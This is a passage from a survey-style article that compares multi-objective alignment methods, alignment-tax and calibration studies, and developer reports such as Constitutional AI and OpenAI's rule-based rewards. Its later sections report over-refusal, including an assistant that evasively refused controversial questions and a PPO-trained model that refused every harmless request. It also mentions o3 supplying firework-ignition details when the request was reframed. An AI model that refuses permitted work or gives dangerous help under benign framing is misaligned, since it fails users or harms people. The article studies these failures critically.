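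The table gives no hypervolume for MORLHF, but Lee and colleagues plotted its front and found that MAESTRO matched or exceeded it. This is odd if we take MORLHF as the ideal, because MORLHF trains a separate model on each weighted reward, while MAESTRO trains one model on all of them. With full training and equal constraints, the shared model should at best match the separate ones. Where MAESTRO was ahead, the MORLHF runs had probably stopped short of their optimum, since each lasted one epoch. MAESTRO's descriptions of the attributes may also have helped, because removing them made its fronts worse.

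Another possible cause is the KL penalty. Lee and colleagues point out that the same coefficient can restrain a shared model and a dedicated one to different degrees. When they reduced MAESTRO's penalty to compensate, its fronts improved, but the lower penalty also allowed more divergence.

The difference in compute depends on how many trade-offs a developer needs. The 102 GPU hours covered eleven MORLHF models at about 9.3 hours each, so a developer who wants a single fixed trade-off would need about the same compute for either method.

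### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler method than reinforcement learning. It scores the answers in an existing dataset and keeps those near the dataset's own Pareto front. Each weighting of the attributes corresponds to a line through the space of scores, and the 100 answers nearest that line become the training data for one model. A second round repeats this with answers generated by the first models. On HH-RLHF, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the attributes, ParetoHqD had a hypervolume of 0.75, compared with 0.63 for RiC, 0.51 for MODPO, 0.38 for MORLHF and 0.36 for rewarded soups.

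UC-MOA replaces weighted sums with a library of curved utility functions, each representing a different kind of user. The method tags each training answer with the function that ranks it highest, and a user later selects a tag. In Cheng and colleagues' plots, its fronts lie outside those of MORLHF, rewarded soups and RiC. Twelve volunteers also compared UC-MOA and RiC answers meant to be both funny and helpful, and UC-MOA won 46 of 60 votes. But the votes covered five prompts with one pair of answers each, so they are closer to five independent observations than to sixty.

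*Beyond Compromise*, from April 2026, used the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Its method, PLC, modifies PPO so that training can ignore a loss on one attribute when the others gain enough. At equal weights on HH-RLHF, the AI judge's average score was 7.49 for PLC, 6.49 for RiC and 6.18 for rewarded soups. A model trained on a single attribute averaged 7.13, higher than every multi-objective method in the comparison except PLC.

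Many of these studies include both rewarded soups and RiC, so comparing these two methods is the best test of whether the studies agree. Hypervolumes are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Task | Measure | Rewarded soups | RiC | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | HH-RLHF, helpful–harmless | Hypervolume | 1.06 | 0.45 | Soups |
| Xie and colleagues | HH-RLHF, helpful–humour | Hypervolume | 1.12 | 0.66 | Soups |
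| Gu and colleagues | HH-RLHF, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume | 0.36 | 0.63 | RiC |
| *Beyond Compromise* | HH-RLHF, equal weights | Judge's average | 6.18 | 6.49 | RiC |
| Lee and colleagues | BeaverTails, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume | 8.79 | 6.60 | Soups |
| Lee and colleagues | BeaverTails, humour–helpful | Hypervolume | 5.54 | 4.55 | Soups |
| Xie and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Hypervolume | 0.61 | 1.23 | RiC |
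| Lee and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Hypervolume | 0.92 | 1.32 | RiC |

The clearest reversal is between the studies by Xie and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues. Both groups trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF and scored helpfulness and harmlessness with public reward models. Soups had more than twice RiC's hypervolume in one study, but RiC had nearly twice that of soups in the other.

RiC came out ahead on summaries in both tests. This advantage is less useful than it looks, because only 6 of its 11 weightings produced points on the front in Xie and colleagues' test, and Gu and colleagues also found that the points on its summary front were poorly spread.

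Two other results replicated better. Bone Soups beat plain soups in tests by both its inventors and a rival group. Multi-objective decoding (MOD), which combines the specialists' next-word predictions instead of their weights, came within 3% of rewarded soups on all four tasks that Xie and colleagues and Gu and colleagues tested. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found a 29% advantage for MOD, but used a different base model, Alpaca-7B, and specialists trained with DPO.

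In five of these six studies, the method the paper introduced came first on every task, judged by hypervolume, or by the plotted fronts where a study gave no hypervolumes. The exception is Xie and colleagues' summarisation test, where RiC beat Bone Soups by 1.23 to 1.12. Results on other measures are less uniform. For example, MAESTRO came only third on the inner product for summaries. MAESTRO, ParetoHqD, UC-MOA and PLC never appear in one another's comparisons, so there is no direct evidence about which of them is best.

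### What besides merit could reverse a ranking

Baselines with the same name may differ between papers. Dividing each study's reported cost by its number of training runs shows how large the differences can be.

| GPU hours | Lee and colleagues (BeaverTails) | Cheng and colleagues (HH-RLHF) | Gu and colleagues (HH-RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF, per model | 9 | 73 | 455 |
| Rewarded soups, per specialist | 9 | 35 | 462 |
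| RiC, in total | 20 | 20 | 132 |
| The study's own method, in total | 9 | 11 | 56 |

Differences in hardware and dataset size explain part of this spread, but they can't easily explain why the methods' relative compute use changes between studies. Rewarded soups used seven times as much compute as RiC in Gu and colleagues' study and slightly less than RiC in Lee and colleagues'. The soups with far more training relative to RiC were the ones that lost to it, so the extra training evidently didn't help them and may have hurt them.

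The answers themselves show some evidence of harm. Gu and colleagues counted an answer as broken if it had fewer than five words or used any short phrase more than three times. By this test, 31% of the answers from rewarded soups were broken, as were 35% from MORLHF and 42% from RiC, compared with 7% from ParetoHqD. The test is crude, since a sound answer that uses "you can" four times may also fail it. Even so, RiC had the second-best hypervolume and the second-highest rate of broken answers, so a high hypervolume did not rule out defects that a reader would notice at once.

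The number of weightings also affects the area a front covers. Gu and colleagues gave MORLHF and MODPO five weightings because they take a lot of compute, and gave the other methods eleven. With fewer points, the front has larger steps and covers less area. If the true front were a quarter circle of radius 1, with the reference point at its centre, eleven evenly spaced models would cover an area of 0.74 and five would cover 0.67, about 10% less. A correction of that size would widen MORLHF's small lead over rewarded soups, but it probably wouldn't lift MODPO above RiC.

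Some methods are fragile when another group runs them. Bone Soups has a mixing parameter $\beta$, the share of its main reward in each ingredient's training. Lee and colleagues found that the front collapsed at some values, especially 0.6, one of the three values that Xie and colleagues considered. A likely reason is the formula for merging. For a user who cares about one attribute only, it takes

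$$\frac{\beta}{2\beta-1} \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{1-\beta}{2\beta-1}$$

parts of the two ingredients. At $\beta = 0.8$ these are 1.33 and −0.33, but at $\beta = 0.6$ they are 3 and −2. The merged model then lies far outside the range between the ingredients, and any accidental difference between them grows threefold relative to the second ingredient. Xie and colleagues' short trial runs, which covered 20% of training, were meant to screen out bad values. On long answers with a smaller model, their results varied little between 0.7 and 0.8. Lee and colleagues used 0.7 throughout, so their comparison avoided the collapse but didn't tune the value for each task.

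MO-ODPO fared worse. Its original experiments updated all the parameters of a larger model, PaLM 2. Lee and colleagues had no code for the method, so they rebuilt it with low-rank adapters on Llama-2-7B and tried three learning rates, three weight distributions and two KL penalties. The points on the front stayed close together even after further epochs. They suggest that MO-ODPO needs a model that already produces answers with different strengths. If one of two sampled answers is better on both attributes, it wins under every weighting, and the model can't learn about trade-offs from that pair.

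That explanation may be incomplete. Lee and colleagues' harmlessness and helpfulness models disagreed about most pairs of answers. If they also disagreed about most of the pairs that MO-ODPO sampled, most of its labels could have changed with the weights. Lee and colleagues sensibly attribute the failure to their setting and leave MO-ODPO out of the hypervolume table. But they reimplemented Panacea too, so its low scores in that table deserve the same caution.

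Learning rates are another likely cause of disagreement. Lee and colleagues trained RiC's first stage at a rate of $1.41 \times 10^{-4}$, while *Beyond Compromise* used $10^{-5}$, about a fourteenth of that. RiC lost to soups in Lee and colleagues' study and beat them in *Beyond Compromise*, although the base models also differed. Lee and colleagues did compare their method, MAESTRO, with its strongest rival, Bone Soups, at three learning rates. Both methods' fronts moved, but MAESTRO stayed ahead at each rate.

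A single setting can matter as much as the choice of method. When *Beyond Compromise* varied the parameter that controls PLC's tolerance for losses, the sum of the humour and helpfulness scores ranged from 1.66 to about 2.7. The paper lists the value with the lowest sum among its training settings, so PLC may perform better with tuning than its main results suggest.

The choice of metric can change how methods rank. In Lin and colleagues' comparison of four methods, GenARM, which steers a frozen model with one small reward model per attribute, came second on hypervolume but last on the inner product. Hypervolume counts a good trade-off regardless of which weights produced it, whereas the inner product favors a method only if its trade-offs suit the weights users requested. The reference point can also change a hypervolume ranking, and both *Beyond Compromise* and Lee and colleagues based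 theirs on the worst scores among the methods tested.

Some pairs of attributes trade off so little that a front has limited use for comparing methods. Lee and colleagues scored summaries with an OpenAssistant reward model and a faithfulness detector, and MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every weighting. Even MORLHF's models barely spread out along the front. Cheng and colleagues used the same two scorers for one of the fronts on which UC-MOA beat its rivals. If the pair offers almost no trade-off, that win mainly shows that UC-MOA's summaries scored higher overall.

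### A precedent from multi-task learning

A similar problem arose in research on training one network for several tasks, such as translation into several languages. Researchers had developed specialised optimisers that adjust how each task influences training, and many papers reported improvements over a plain weighted sum of the tasks' losses. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tuned the weighted sums properly, compared whole trade-off curves, and found that the specialised optimisers did no better. Earlier comparisons had often tested a new optimiser against one poorly chosen weighting, and the optimiser had only reached a different point on a curve that other weightings could also reach.

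The result may not hold for alignment, where reinforcement learning is less stable and the scores come from imperfect reward models. But PLC is close to the methods that Xin and colleagues tested, because it also changes how each objective influences an update. *Beyond Compromise* removed PLC's special rule, which leaves roughly a weighted sum, and found that training levelled off at lower rewards. To meet Xin and colleagues' standard, the paper would also need to tune the weighted sum separately and sweep its weights. It does not include MORLHF as a baseline.

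### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Every method should start from the same SFT model and use the same training prompts, attribute models and limit on answer length. These conditions are fairly easy to meet, and most of the studies meet them within their own comparisons. Equal tuning is harder. It requires the same number of trial runs for each method, with settings chosen on prompts excluded from the final test. Copying one group's settings to every method favors whichever method those settings suit.

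Methods should also be compared at equal compute, which can reasonably be set per model or for the whole front. Giving each model the same compute shows whether a single conditioned model can match a dedicated one. Giving each method the same total compute shows what front a developer can get from that budget, and MORLHF will usually do poorly here because it must divide the budget among its models. A study should report both comparisons, along with each model's KL divergence from the SFT model, since two methods with the same KL penalty can end up at very different distances from it.

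Researchers should score every method using the same number of weightings, repeated training runs and a reference point that stays fixed when someone adds a baseline. They could also check the results with attribute models that none of the methods trained against. When Lee and colleagues did this, MAESTRO stayed ahead and RiC fell well behind. Researchers could also publish the average score on each attribute at every weighting, together with sample answers, so that other groups could recompute the hypervolumes from a common reference point and check whether a method's high-scoring answers were readable.

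## Checkpoint studies of regressions that a single score misses

An alignment method can outscore others on a benchmark and still leave a model worse at something than it was before training. To find such regressions, researchers score a model on several attributes before, during and after alignment. Many of these studies examine the alignment tax, the loss of other abilities that comes with preference training.

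### Reward against abilities learned in pretraining

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured this tax on OpenLLaMA-3B. They fine-tuned it on chat conversations to get an SFT model, then trained that model on HH-RLHF with ten rounds of best-of-$n$ selection. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those answers.

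Besides reward, they tracked common-sense question answering, reading comprehension and translation from French to English. As training went on, reward rose while translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Common sense improved at first and then declined. Tracking reward alone would have missed these declines.

These tests compare outputs with reference answers, so they don't share the reward model's quirks, but they have their own. The reading score, F1, measures how closely the words in an answer match those in the correct one, so extra words lower it. If the correct answer is "1969" and the model writes "It happened in 1969", the answer scores 0.4 instead of 1. Some of the fall could therefore come from a wordier style rather than worse comprehension.

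Lin and colleagues then compared ways to reduce the tax:

- stopping training early, after two, four, six or eight rounds
- penalising changes to the weights
- training only low-rank adapters
- distillation, which penalises outputs that differ from the SFT model's
- averaging the weights of the SFT model and the fully trained model

Varying the strength of each remedy gives a curve of reward against ability. All of them preserved some ability but lowered reward somewhat. Weight averaging had a better front than nearly all the others. It works like the rewarded soups described earlier, except that it mixes a model with its earlier version instead of mixing two reward specialists.

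Averaging also gave a better trade-off than a larger KL penalty in PPO. Experience replay, which mixes pretraining text into preference training, was the strongest alternative. Even with four times as much replayed text as preference data, replay beat averaging only on reading comprehension. The pretraining data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, so the replayed sample may have included too little text relevant to the other two abilities.

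When Lin and colleagues averaged only the lowest 8 of the model's 26 layers and left the rest as trained, both reward and the tested abilities improved. The partly averaged model therefore dominated the fully trained one, so part of the alignment tax appears to have been avoidable. They suggest that low layers handle basic features, such as word meanings, which chat and the other tasks both need, but their supporting proof covers only a much simpler one-layer classifier.

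### Accuracy against calibration

A model can also become less reliable without becoming much less accurate. If a model is well calibrated, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \rvert$$

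Here group $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $n$ answers. A model that answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 40 right has an ECE of 0.5.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared pretrained models with the aligned versions their developers released. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%, while its expected calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.53. If the aligned model is overconfident at every confidence level, these figures imply an average confidence of about 93%.

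Calibration also worsened in all seven models tested on MMLU-Pro. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.02–0.07 before alignment to 0.33–0.66 afterwards. Accuracy fell in four models and rose in three, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen no consistent problem. The baseline was the pretrained model rather than an SFT model, so the comparison can't show how much of the damage came from preference training.

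Hu and colleagues also interpolated between the weights of the base model and the aligned model, using a coefficient $\lambda$ that is 0 for the base model and 1 for the aligned one. The table shows part of the sweep for Gemma-3-12B and adds two scores that are not in the plot of accuracy against calibration. Instruction following is the share of checkable instructions, such as a minimum word count, that the model follows. The toxicity score comes from the ToxiGen test, and higher is safer.

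| $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | Instruction following | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | 43.9% | 0.13 | 26.6% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (aligned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

Every merge from 0.1 to 0.7 is more accurate than both parents. Accuracy rises and falls smoothly over the sweep, so a lucky score at one setting is unlikely to explain the gain. The base model is better calibrated than any merge, so the best merges dominate only the aligned parent, although Hu and colleagues describe them as dominating their parents.

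On accuracy and calibration alone, the front consists of the base model and the merges from 0.1 to 0.4. Even the base model dominates the aligned one on these two measures, but they miss the gains from alignment in instruction following and toxicity, shown in the last two columns. The most accurate merge, at 0.4, follows only about half as many instructions as the aligned model, and its toxicity score is back at the base model's level. Even the merge at 0.9 loses about two-thirds of the improvement in toxicity. Adding either column as a third axis puts the aligned model back on the front.

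The toxicity score hardly changes between the base model and the halfway merge, so scores may have reached the test's floor there, leaving it unable to distinguish these models. Hu and colleagues report the toxicity results and warn developers to test merged models for safety, but they also argue that a merge is at least as safe as its base model, which anyone can already download. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B don't quite support this, because all nine merges do worse than the base model on the toxicity test, scoring 57.8 to 59.3 against 60.3, and most score slightly higher on a test of hazardous knowledge. The differences are small, but a merge can evidently be worse than both of its parents, as well as better.

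The loss of calibration may also be easier to repair than it appears from the front. Temperature scaling lowers a model's confidence without changing which answer it ranks first, so it could reduce ECE and leave accuracy the same. Hu and colleagues object that it needs labelled examples for each task and can't improve accuracy. Still, a developer who wants to keep the aligned model's safety training might prefer it to merging.

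### Scores from successive checkpoints

Interpolated models can't show when a regression began, because they were never stages of training. *MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) plots actual checkpoints from the training of role-playing agents, models that answer in character. GPT-4o scored each answer on basic dialogue, knowledge of the persona, and style. The training method gives more weight to whichever reward is rising fastest relative to its recent trend, and it ignores some sampled answers that do badly on that reward but well on others.

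For each pair of rewards, they plotted the checkpoints, drew the Pareto front over the whole run and marked the final model. Their method reached the front earlier than a version without its multi-objective step and kept better trade-offs. The axes are the training rewards, so the plots show how well each method optimised GPT-4o's scores. Separate tests are needed to detect regressions on other tasks.

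One such test, RoleMRC, did reveal losses. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B before and after training with the method.

| RoleMRC score | SFT model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge range | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Style compliance | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Nested instructions | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Multi-turn instructions | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Instruction priority | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The average score rose by 0.10, but the model became worse at following instructions over several turns and at deciding which instructions take priority. The gain came entirely from style, as the average of the other four scores fell from 0.67 to 0.64. GPT-4o judged both the training and the test answers, so the near-perfect style score may partly reflect its preferences.

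An experiment with Qwen3-8B is even closer to the invented example in which a model's average stayed at 5.5 while its harmlessness collapsed. When Liao and colleagues trained the model on the style reward alone, its RoleMRC average barely changed, from 0.57 to 0.56, but its multi-turn score fell from 0.66 to 0.39 and its instruction-priority score from 0.88 to 0.35. Training Qwen3-8B with the full method improved all five scores, so role-play training doesn't by itself cause these losses.

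*APEX*, the study of image models, summarized ten checkpoints of each run by their cumulative hypervolume, the total volume that the checkpoints so far dominate. It ended at about 0.0010 for the new method and 0.0003 for training with equal fixed weights. However, cumulative hypervolume can never fall, because adding a checkpoint can't shrink the region that earlier ones dominate. If every checkpoint in the second half of a run got worse on all attributes, the curve would go flat.

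The fixed-weight curve flattened late in training, but only the separate reward curves show why. Text accuracy had levelled off near 0.88 and the aesthetic score was stuck, so the model had stopped improving but had not collapsed.

Some regressions do show up in a single score. In Lin and colleagues' PPO runs, training with too small a KL penalty could collapse, and the reward dropped suddenly when it did. The model then refused to answer or wrote incomplete sentences. A single score misses a regression when a gain elsewhere outweighs the loss, or when losing the ability doesn't affect the score.

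Two overall scores can rank the same checkpoints differently. Lin and colleagues trained a model with DPO and tested it every half epoch. Its loss on held-out preference pairs was lowest after one epoch, but its reward was slightly higher after half an epoch. They kept the one-epoch checkpoint, though they could not have told from either measure which of the two translated better.

### Win rates beside separate scores

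Most of the evidence so far compares separate scores with a reward or an average. There is less evidence about win rates, because few studies report both an overall win rate and separate scores for the same models.

Lin and colleagues averaged Zephyr-7B-β, a DPO-trained chat model, with its SFT version, using a different proportion for each third of the layers. GPT-4 then compared the original and averaged models' answers with its own. Averaging raised the win rate from 8.1% to 9.3%. Reading comprehension also rose from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and common sense slightly, so the higher win rate did not come with a loss on any of these measures. For a second model, based on Gemma, reading comprehension rose from 41.2 to 42.5 but the win rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.5%, so the win rate barely reflected the gain in reading comprehension.

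The image models in *APEX* are a weak example in the other direction. PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between images, is similar to a preference judge. Training only for legible text raised the average PickScore from 21.7 to 22.4, even though it also caused the slight dips in visual quality mentioned earlier.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) split the win rate further in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They trained LLaMA-7B on a mixture of instruction and safety preferences, using PPO, DPO and two related methods, ORPO and KTO. A larger Llama model compared each answer with a reference answer, one attribute at a time. The table gives the share of answers the larger model rated at least as good as the reference, on prompts similar to the training data. Proactivity means offering constructive guidance when refusing a harmful request.

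| Model | Factuality | Conciseness | Proactivity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.0% | 61.2% | 53.9% | 86.0% |
| PPO | 77.6% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 95.9% |
| DPO | 76.5% | 43.1% | 94.0% | 96.6% |
| ORPO | 77.6% | 61.9% | 72.8% | 93.4% |
| KTO | 79.7% | 40.1% | 86.3% | 98.0% |

DPO and KTO made the model safer and more proactive but much less concise. Janiak and colleagues attribute this to longer answers, which the instruction data tended to favour. An overall judge might reward the extra length as thoroughness or penalise it as padding. The paper's tables give no overall win rate, so they can't show which would happen.

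The conciseness scores are also the least reliable. People agreed with the judge on only 63% of conciseness decisions, compared with 98% for safety. PPO's score is particularly doubtful because the paper gives two incompatible figures for it at a lower sampling temperature, 64% and 31%. If 31% is correct, PPO would be the least concise method instead of the most concise.

On similar prompts, DPO cut the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 19.5% to 1.5%, while false refusals of harmless requests stayed near 1%, so the safety gains did not come from refusing everything. Scoring false refusals separately from harmful answers also helped with PPO. Janiak and colleagues found that false refusals rose steeply once KL divergence exceeded 6, so they chose a penalty that kept it below that level. A safety score that counted only harmful answers would not have shown this rise.

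*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested models aligned on general-purpose preferences for toxicity, stereotypical bias, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy, which general preference labels may not capture. Alignment did not reliably improve these attributes and often made them worse. Annotators choose the answer they prefer overall, so a model can satisfy them and still become less truthful. The results support testing each attribute separately, but they don't establish how often an attribute gets worse while the win rate rises.

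Win rates can hide regressions, as the arithmetic of weighted judges shows, and rewards and averages have hidden them in real training runs. None of these studies reports an overall win rate for language models rising while a separately measured attribute clearly falls. This would be easy to test by running a preference judge on checkpoints that already have attribute scores.

### A table or a front

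A table of separate scores would have exposed every regression described above, without a Pareto front. Lin and colleagues could have listed reading scores by training round. Two numbers are enough to show Gemma's loss of calibration, and the falls in multi-turn instruction following and conciseness already come from tables.

A front can help show whether another method would have lost less ability for the same reward. Suppose one method ends with a reward of 2.0 and a reading score of 30, and another ends with 1.5 and 35. These final scores alone don't show whether the second method is better at preserving ability or simply trained less. If stopping the first method early gives a reward of 1.5 and a reading score of 33, the second method is better at that reward, but if the reading score is 37, the first is better.

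PPO and DPO had almost the same safety score in Janiak and colleagues' test, 95.9% and 96.6%, so a large difference in safety can't explain their difference in conciseness. But DPO was also far more proactive, which may explain it, since offering guidance makes responses longer. To learn whether DPO is less concise at equal safety and proactivity, the researchers would need to test several settings of each method.

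As with soups, the simplest alternative to merging the Gemma models is to route each prompt at random to either the base model or the aligned model. If we assume that the calibration error of this mixture is the weighted average of the two models' errors, we can compare it with a merge at the same error. The merge at $\lambda = 0.9$ has an ECE of 0.43 and follows 76% of instructions. A mixture with that ECE would send about 80% of prompts to the aligned model and follow about 65% of instructions. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the merge follows 27% of instructions, while a mixture with the same ECE would follow about 31%. The sweep therefore shows that merging is better near the aligned model but not near the base model, which we could not have learned from those two models' scores alone.

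Toxicity, the third attribute, complicates this comparison again. The mixture that matches the merge at 0.9 would have a toxicity score of about 78, whereas the merge scores 58. Models that are equal on one attribute can still differ on others, so a two-axis front can hide a regression just as a single score can.

Hu and colleagues' full table of merges contains everything needed for these comparisons, so the benefit comes from testing a range of settings rather than from plotting the results. A plot makes it easier to see which curve lies outside the other and to estimate scores between the tested settings.

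Fronts also have a weakness when the aim is to find regressions. The following invented run resembles Lin and colleagues' common-sense results.

| Training round | Reward | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 60 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 63 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 61 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 54 |

The front consists of rounds 1, 2 and 3. The starting model is excluded because round 1 is better on both scores. Round 3 has the highest reward, so it is on the front even though it is six points worse at common sense than the starting model. As long as reward keeps rising, the newest checkpoint is always on the front, however much ability it has lost.

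A figure that shows only the front, like the MODPO plots, also leaves out any checkpoint that got worse on both attributes. To look for regressions, it is better to plot every checkpoint in order and mark the starting model's score on each axis. Any checkpoint below one of those marks has regressed on that attribute, whether or not it is on the front.

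## Trade-off plots in developers' own reports

Companies that build language models have every checkpoint from their own training runs, so they can plot a whole run more easily than outside researchers can. Anthropic published such a plot in 2022, and Meta and OpenAI published similar ones in 2023 and 2024. The companies' more recent reports compare finished models instead.

### Elo scores across training

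In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to fix the evasiveness of an earlier Anthropic assistant. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. They traced this to the training labels, in which crowdworkers comparing answers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts.

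In the new method, a model critiques and revises its own answers according to about ten written principles, then trains on the revisions. Next, an AI judge uses the principles to compare pairs of answers. Its choices replace human labels for harmlessness, but people still provide the helpfulness labels.

To test the models, crowdworkers talked with them and chose between their answers. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. If one model leads another by $D$ points, its expected win rate is

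$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 means about 76%. The formula is Bradley-Terry's, with one Bradley-Terry point equal to about 174 Elo points. As with reward scores, only differences between scores are meaningful. A model's harmlessness Elo can show that it is safer than other models, but not how often it gives a dangerous answer.

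The main plot shows harmlessness against helpfulness for models with 52 billion parameters. Each training method appears as a line of checkpoints, with those from later in reinforcement learning further to the right. The models trained on human feedback showed a trade-off between the two attributes. The models trained on AI feedback were less harmful at any given level of helpfulness, so their line lies outside the others.

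However, the harmlessness axis also partly reflects evasiveness, because Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Suppose, for example, that two models are equally harmless on 60% of prompts, split the remaining comparisons evenly, and differ only in that one is evasive. Each would win half the time if crowdworkers broke ties by coin flip, but if they always broke them against the evasive model, the other would win 80% of the time and lead by 241 Elo points.

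Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction narrowed the harmlessness gap between the model trained only for helpfulness and the one trained for both attributes. The instruction also complicates the comparison between human and AI feedback. The older labels rewarded evasiveness and the new test penalised it, so some of the new method's lead probably comes from a change in what Anthropic wanted. Retraining the older model on human labels collected under the new instructions would have separated the effect of that change from the effect of the method.

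Meta's Llama 2 paper (2023) plots successive versions of the model, from supervised fine-tuning through several rounds of RLHF, by their win rates against ChatGPT on helpfulness and safety. Meta trained a separate reward model for each because it was hard for a single one to do well on both. During reinforcement learning, the safety score replaced the helpfulness score when a prompt was marked as a safety prompt or when an answer's safety score fell below a threshold.

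Llama 2's developers drew the trade-off plot twice, first with their own reward models as judges and then with GPT-4, because they suspected the reward models would favour Llama 2. Later versions of the model won more than half of the comparisons on both attributes under either judge, but their lead was smaller with GPT-4.

### Over-refusal as an axis

A harmlessness axis alone can't distinguish a careful model from one that refuses everything. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) reports the extreme case, in which a model trained with PPO on human safety labels scored perfectly on safety but refused every harmless request in the test set. The data had too few examples of annotators ranking such refusals low, so the reward model hadn't learned to penalize them. The researchers had to fix the data before they could use the model as a baseline.

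Mu and colleagues measured safety and over-refusal separately. The safety score was the share of answers with no disallowed content. The second score was the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse, so a higher score meant less over-refusal. Their internal test had 588 requests that the model should answer and 750 that it should refuse, covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Many of the harmless requests were borderline, such as asking the model to classify a hateful text.

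Their method replaces most of the human safety labels with rules. A language model estimates the probability that each of several short statements is true of an answer, such as that it contains an apology or judgemental language. The method adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness. The researchers compared this method with training for helpfulness alone and with training that added human safety labels. The human evaluators and the automatic grader both scored the large models.

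| Training | Safe (people) | Not over-refused (people) | F1 (people) | Safe (automatic) | Not over-refused (automatic) | F1 (automatic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 87.0% | 97.8% | 92.1 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.0% | 84.4% | 91.1 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 94.0% | 95.0% | 94.4 |

Adding human safety labels removed the unsafe answers but raised over-refusal from 1.9% to 15.3% in the human evaluation. A developer who tracked only safety would have judged the model with these labels the best of the three.

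F1 is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is stricter than an ordinary average. The model that refused everything would get an F1 of 0 but an average of 50%. F1 can still hide large differences that most developers would care about. According to the automatic grader, the first two models in the table have F1 scores of 92.1 and 91.1, a gap no larger than their standard errors, yet one gives disallowed content in 13% of its answers and the other refuses 16% of harmless requests.

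None of the three models dominates another, so all three are on the front. Comparing the rule-based model with random routing, the baseline used earlier for soups, shows how much the rules helped. Sending a random 57% of prompts to the model with human safety labels and the rest to the helpfulness-only model would match the rule-based model's safety in the human evaluation. That mixture would answer about 90% of harmless requests, compared with 97% for the rule-based model. With the automatic scores, the rule-based model's lead is about 5 points.

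Mu and colleagues plot medium-sized models, with an arrow from each SFT model to the model after PPO, so that any decline during reinforcement learning is visible. Unexpectedly, the helpfulness-only model became safer during PPO, although its training data contained no unsafe requests. They suggest that the data rewarded politeness, which may go along with safety.

A second plot shows the effect of the correction. Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels reduced over-refusals by 16% compared with using that reward model alone. With a reward model trained on outdated safety data, which also led to many needless refusals, adding the rules reduced over-refusals by 10% and improved safety, so the corrected model dominated the original. By contrast, changing the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts during training traded safety against over-refusal. A developer who had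 seen only the endpoints might have mistaken one change for the other.

The automatic scores are somewhat suspect because the grader applied many of the same rules used to train the model. The human evaluators did not know which model wrote each answer, but they were researchers on the team. Their results agree in direction with two tests on public prompts, although the size of the effect varies widely. The model trained with human safety labels refused only 4.5% of requests on XSTest, a set of innocent questions with alarming words (such as how to kill a Python process), but its over-refusal rate was more than three times as high on the internal prompts.

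Mu and colleagues also averaged each result over five checkpoints near the end of PPO, because scores varied so much between them. This avoids inflating the results by picking the best checkpoint, but each arrow therefore ends at an average rather than at a single model that could be released.

### Safe completions and an overall verdict

Counting refusals treats answering and refusing as the only options. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how this approach fails for requests with both innocent and harmful uses. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the request sounded like an engineering problem, but refused outright when a user asked for the same details more bluntly.

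OpenAI's newer method, used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

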